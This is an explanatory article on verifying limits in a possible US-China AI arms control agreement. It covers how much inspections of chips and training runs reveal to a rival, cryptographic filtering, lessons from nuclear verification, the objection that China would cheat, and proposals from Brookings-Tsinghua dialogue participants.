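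Automation makes it more dangerous to verify limits by breaking into networks. Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, warns in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity on its own. The other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Verifiers who routinely broke into networks would keep causing such suspicious activity.

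Consent removes doubt about why an inspector is in a network, but the inspector still learns where the network is weak. Inspection inside an AI data center carries some of the same risk, since a device that a rival attaches to every network cable would be a good place to hide a microphone or a means of sabotage. Designers of such devices therefore try to let the operator see everything the verifier receives.

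The important difference is how much the verifier knows before it asks for access. A verifier of AI limits may be able to establish from outside that a large data center exists, roughly how much power it uses and roughly how many chips that power could run. It can then ask only for the information it still lacks. A verifier of cyber weapons knows almost nothing at the start, so it has to request nearly all the information it needs.

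### What a narrow report gives away

Daley expects that a monitor trying to establish that a training run stayed below a threshold would ask about chip inventories, the connections between chips, chip usage, network traffic and the training work. The answers could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

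Asking for less does not fully solve the problem, because even very short answers add up. Suppose an operator tells the verifier each day only whether a training run has passed 10^25 FLOP and whether it has passed 2 × 10^25. The first answer changes to yes on day 10 and the second on day 20. The run therefore performs 10^25 FLOP in ten days, or 10^24 a day. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, as in the earlier examples, performs about 3.5 × 10^19 in a day:

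10^24 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 29,000 chips

A verifier that knows the number of chips from an inventory and the pace of a training run can work out how much computation the engineers get from each chip, which developers treat as a trade secret. The operator could hide the pace by answering the verifier only after the run ends, but the verifier would then learn of a violation only once the weights were finished and ready to copy.

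Daley mainly argues that better inspection technology can reveal more to a rival. Software that recognises a forbidden run more reliably also extracts more information from harmless data. A series of bare compliance reports might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. The rival can combine these with satellite images, hiring data and publications, and can analyse the records again with the AI available five years later. A cautious government therefore has to allow for abilities that nobody has yet.

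A government that fears what inspection will reveal to a rival will hand over less data. The rival will then have more doubts and ask for more access, which confirms the first government's fears. A stronger monitoring system can therefore shrink the range of terms both sides would accept.

Better analysis can help a spy learn more from inspection data, but it also lets a verifier reach the same confidence with less data. Which effect is larger probably depends on what the inspected side still has to hide. Epoch AI already publishes estimates of the power and chips at large American data centers, so their owners would lose little by declaring the same facts. Outsiders know less about China's chips, so China would reveal more by declaring them. Both countries would have a lot to lose from inspections inside the racks, and nobody has measured whether improvements in analysis help the inspector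 more than the spy.

### Separating compliance from everything else

Daley's remedy is a requirement he calls filterability: the system has to separate evidence of compliance from other information, and the inspected side has to be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. A promise from inspectors to ignore what they see by accident isn't enough. Before using a method, the technical body running the agreement would work out what a rival could learn from it, including by repeating the same question and combining the answers with other data. The calculation above is the sort of leak this test should find.

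Cryptography is one way to build the filter. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes techniques that let one side run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to the other side without showing the data. The program might add up the operations in a data center's training log and return only the statement that no run exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The verifier could be sure the sum was right without seeing any of the log.

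However, the proof covers only what the log records. If the operator never recorded the work of 5,000 chips, the program will correctly add up an incomplete list. Making the list complete takes sensors, seals or visits, which bring back some of the exposure. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it still conjecture whether the same could work for a whole treaty against a hostile state. An agreement's filters also cannot limit what a rival's spies learn by other means.

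Nuclear inspectors could do much of their work with a low-tech method: checking what left a missile factory, without studying what went on inside. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian factory, where they x-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same kind of job in Utah.

The nearest equivalent for AI is recording new chips as they leave the factory, which reveals little about how anyone will use them. The method works less well at data centers, because a finished model can be sent out over a cable along with ordinary traffic, or used without leaving the site, whereas a missile has to leave through the gate in a large container.

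### How much doubt a government accepts

In early 1963, while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Inspections could help settle unclear cases, but each was also an opportunity to spy. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt to accept. No seismologist had calculated that three inspections were too few and seven were enough.

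Opponents of a nuclear test ban could use the remaining doubt. Setting off a nuclear explosion in a large enough underground cavity weakens the shock that reaches distant seismographs, but how much this would help a cheat depended on the rock, the cost of digging and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents could choose the assumptions most favourable to the cheat and conclude that verification was impossible, while supporters could point out how hard the trick would be.

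The same thing could easily happen with a compute threshold. A politician who dislikes the agreement can ask whether it would detect a training run split among 300 basements and using the most efficient algorithm anyone has imagined. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive inspection, which gives opponents in the other country a reason to object. Daley would have the parties test methods of evasion in advance, under agreed assumptions, and publish the range of uncertainty without publishing instructions for cheating. Anyone could still change the standard later, but the change would be easier to see.

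In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) draw related lessons from nuclear verification. Both have experience in nuclear weapons policy, and they think politics has obstructed verification more than technology has. They warn against planning only for the worst case, because no monitoring system can exclude every danger a worried government can imagine. They also recommend doing the technical work before an agreement looks likely.

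As a precedent, the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban treaty's monitoring system. Daley thinks AI would need a much faster process, since the chips would be replaced before a twenty-year effort produced an agreed method for checking them.

Panda and McKeon also object that AI researchers mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that civilian nuclear programs are civilian, and must notice in time if someone diverts enough material to make a weapon. Under arms control agreements, rival states check each other's compliance with limits. They may use intrusive inspections, as under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or only remote sensors, as in the monitoring network for nuclear tests.

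A government that opens a civilian reactor to the IAEA can keep its military secrets elsewhere, but a treaty capping the total compute of the United States and China would have to count the chips their armed forces use. The IAEA's cameras are evidence that continuous monitoring works technically, but weaker evidence that two military rivals would allow it.

Advice against worst-case thinking is also harder to follow for AI. A few hidden missiles make little difference to a country that already has thousands, so a missile treaty can tolerate some cheating. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. If one secret training run could give its owner a lasting advantage, verifiers would have to catch it. But governments that expect any lead to be short can accept much more doubt about compliance.

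### The objection that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control entirely in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist and founder of semiconductor companies. They claim that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say American law would make American companies comply with a treaty, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China is behind in leading models and hardware, so slowing everyone else down would help it catch up.

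They also argue that past arms control treaties restricted what the United States could learn about the weapons covered, while an adversary that ignored the limits learned more and could gain an advantage. They expect an AI agreement to work little better.

Dodge and Hochberg offer little direct evidence of Chinese intentions on AI. They rely mainly on China's record in trade agreements and on comparisons with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet Union. But a government can worry that its rival will cheat without having proof, so the objection deserves an answer even if China's intentions are unknown.

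One answer is that countries usually want verification because they suspect each other. American inspectors stood outside the missile factory because Washington did not want to rely on Moscow's word. Expecting a rival to cheat is a strong reason to reject an agreement without inspection, such as a promise to keep a human in control, but a weaker reason to reject one that would detect cheating early.

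Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification against an adversary "almost impossible", because the same model can write a legal brief and then plan a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. (According to their note, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of the article, and they edited it.) This is a good objection to limits on use. But inspectors can count chips and read a power meter, so the article goes too far in adding that chip time and electricity cannot be subject to inspections or ceilings.

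The policy they prefer also depends on tracking hardware. They want the United States to deny China and its allies chips, manufacturing tools and access to cloud computing, but they admit that some restricted goods and services get through. In one of their examples, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. If officials cannot track chips well enough to verify a treaty, they will also have trouble enforcing export controls, which give them no right to inspect data centers in China.

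Their history is more persuasive on what happens after detection. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty but lacked the political will to stop it. Daley proposes that the parties agree on consequences in advance, such as tougher inspections or a loss of access to each other's markets. If China broke a treaty, the United States could also leave it and resume its own training runs. It would still have lost the time between the first violation and its discovery, so the harm from cheating depends largely on how quickly verifiers notice it.

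If China is behind, Washington may be the more reluctant party. Daley observes that the weaker side may welcome early warning of what its rival is building, while a side that expects to stay ahead has no reason to provide it. Trump has warned that broad restraints on AI could give China an advantage, according to The Straits Times.

### What American and Chinese experts propose

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have convened a dialogue since 2019. In September 2026, two of its participants published proposals for reducing the military risks of AI. None of the proposals that The Straits Times describes involves inspecting data centers. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack by the United States or China on the other's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. The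 other participant, Jiang, proposed red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons, and a military hotline for AI incidents. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* likewise presents an American and a Chinese perspective on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

These limits on use and measures for handling accidents would reveal little, because neither government would have to show the other its chips, code or command centers. Without that access, neither could confirm that the other was complying. Jiang wants both governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because otherwise they could use the same words for very different degrees of machine autonomy. A shared definition would make violations easier to describe, but it wouldn't help either government detect them.

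Even the proposal for a hotline may be optimistic. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, and other experts doubt the value of the existing military hotline, because Chinese officials refused to take American calls when a suspected Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the official dialogue should not aim for arms control. It disagrees with Chris McGuire, who wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo has suggested a crisis-management mechanism with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. Brookings considers even this too ambitious for the next phase of the talks.
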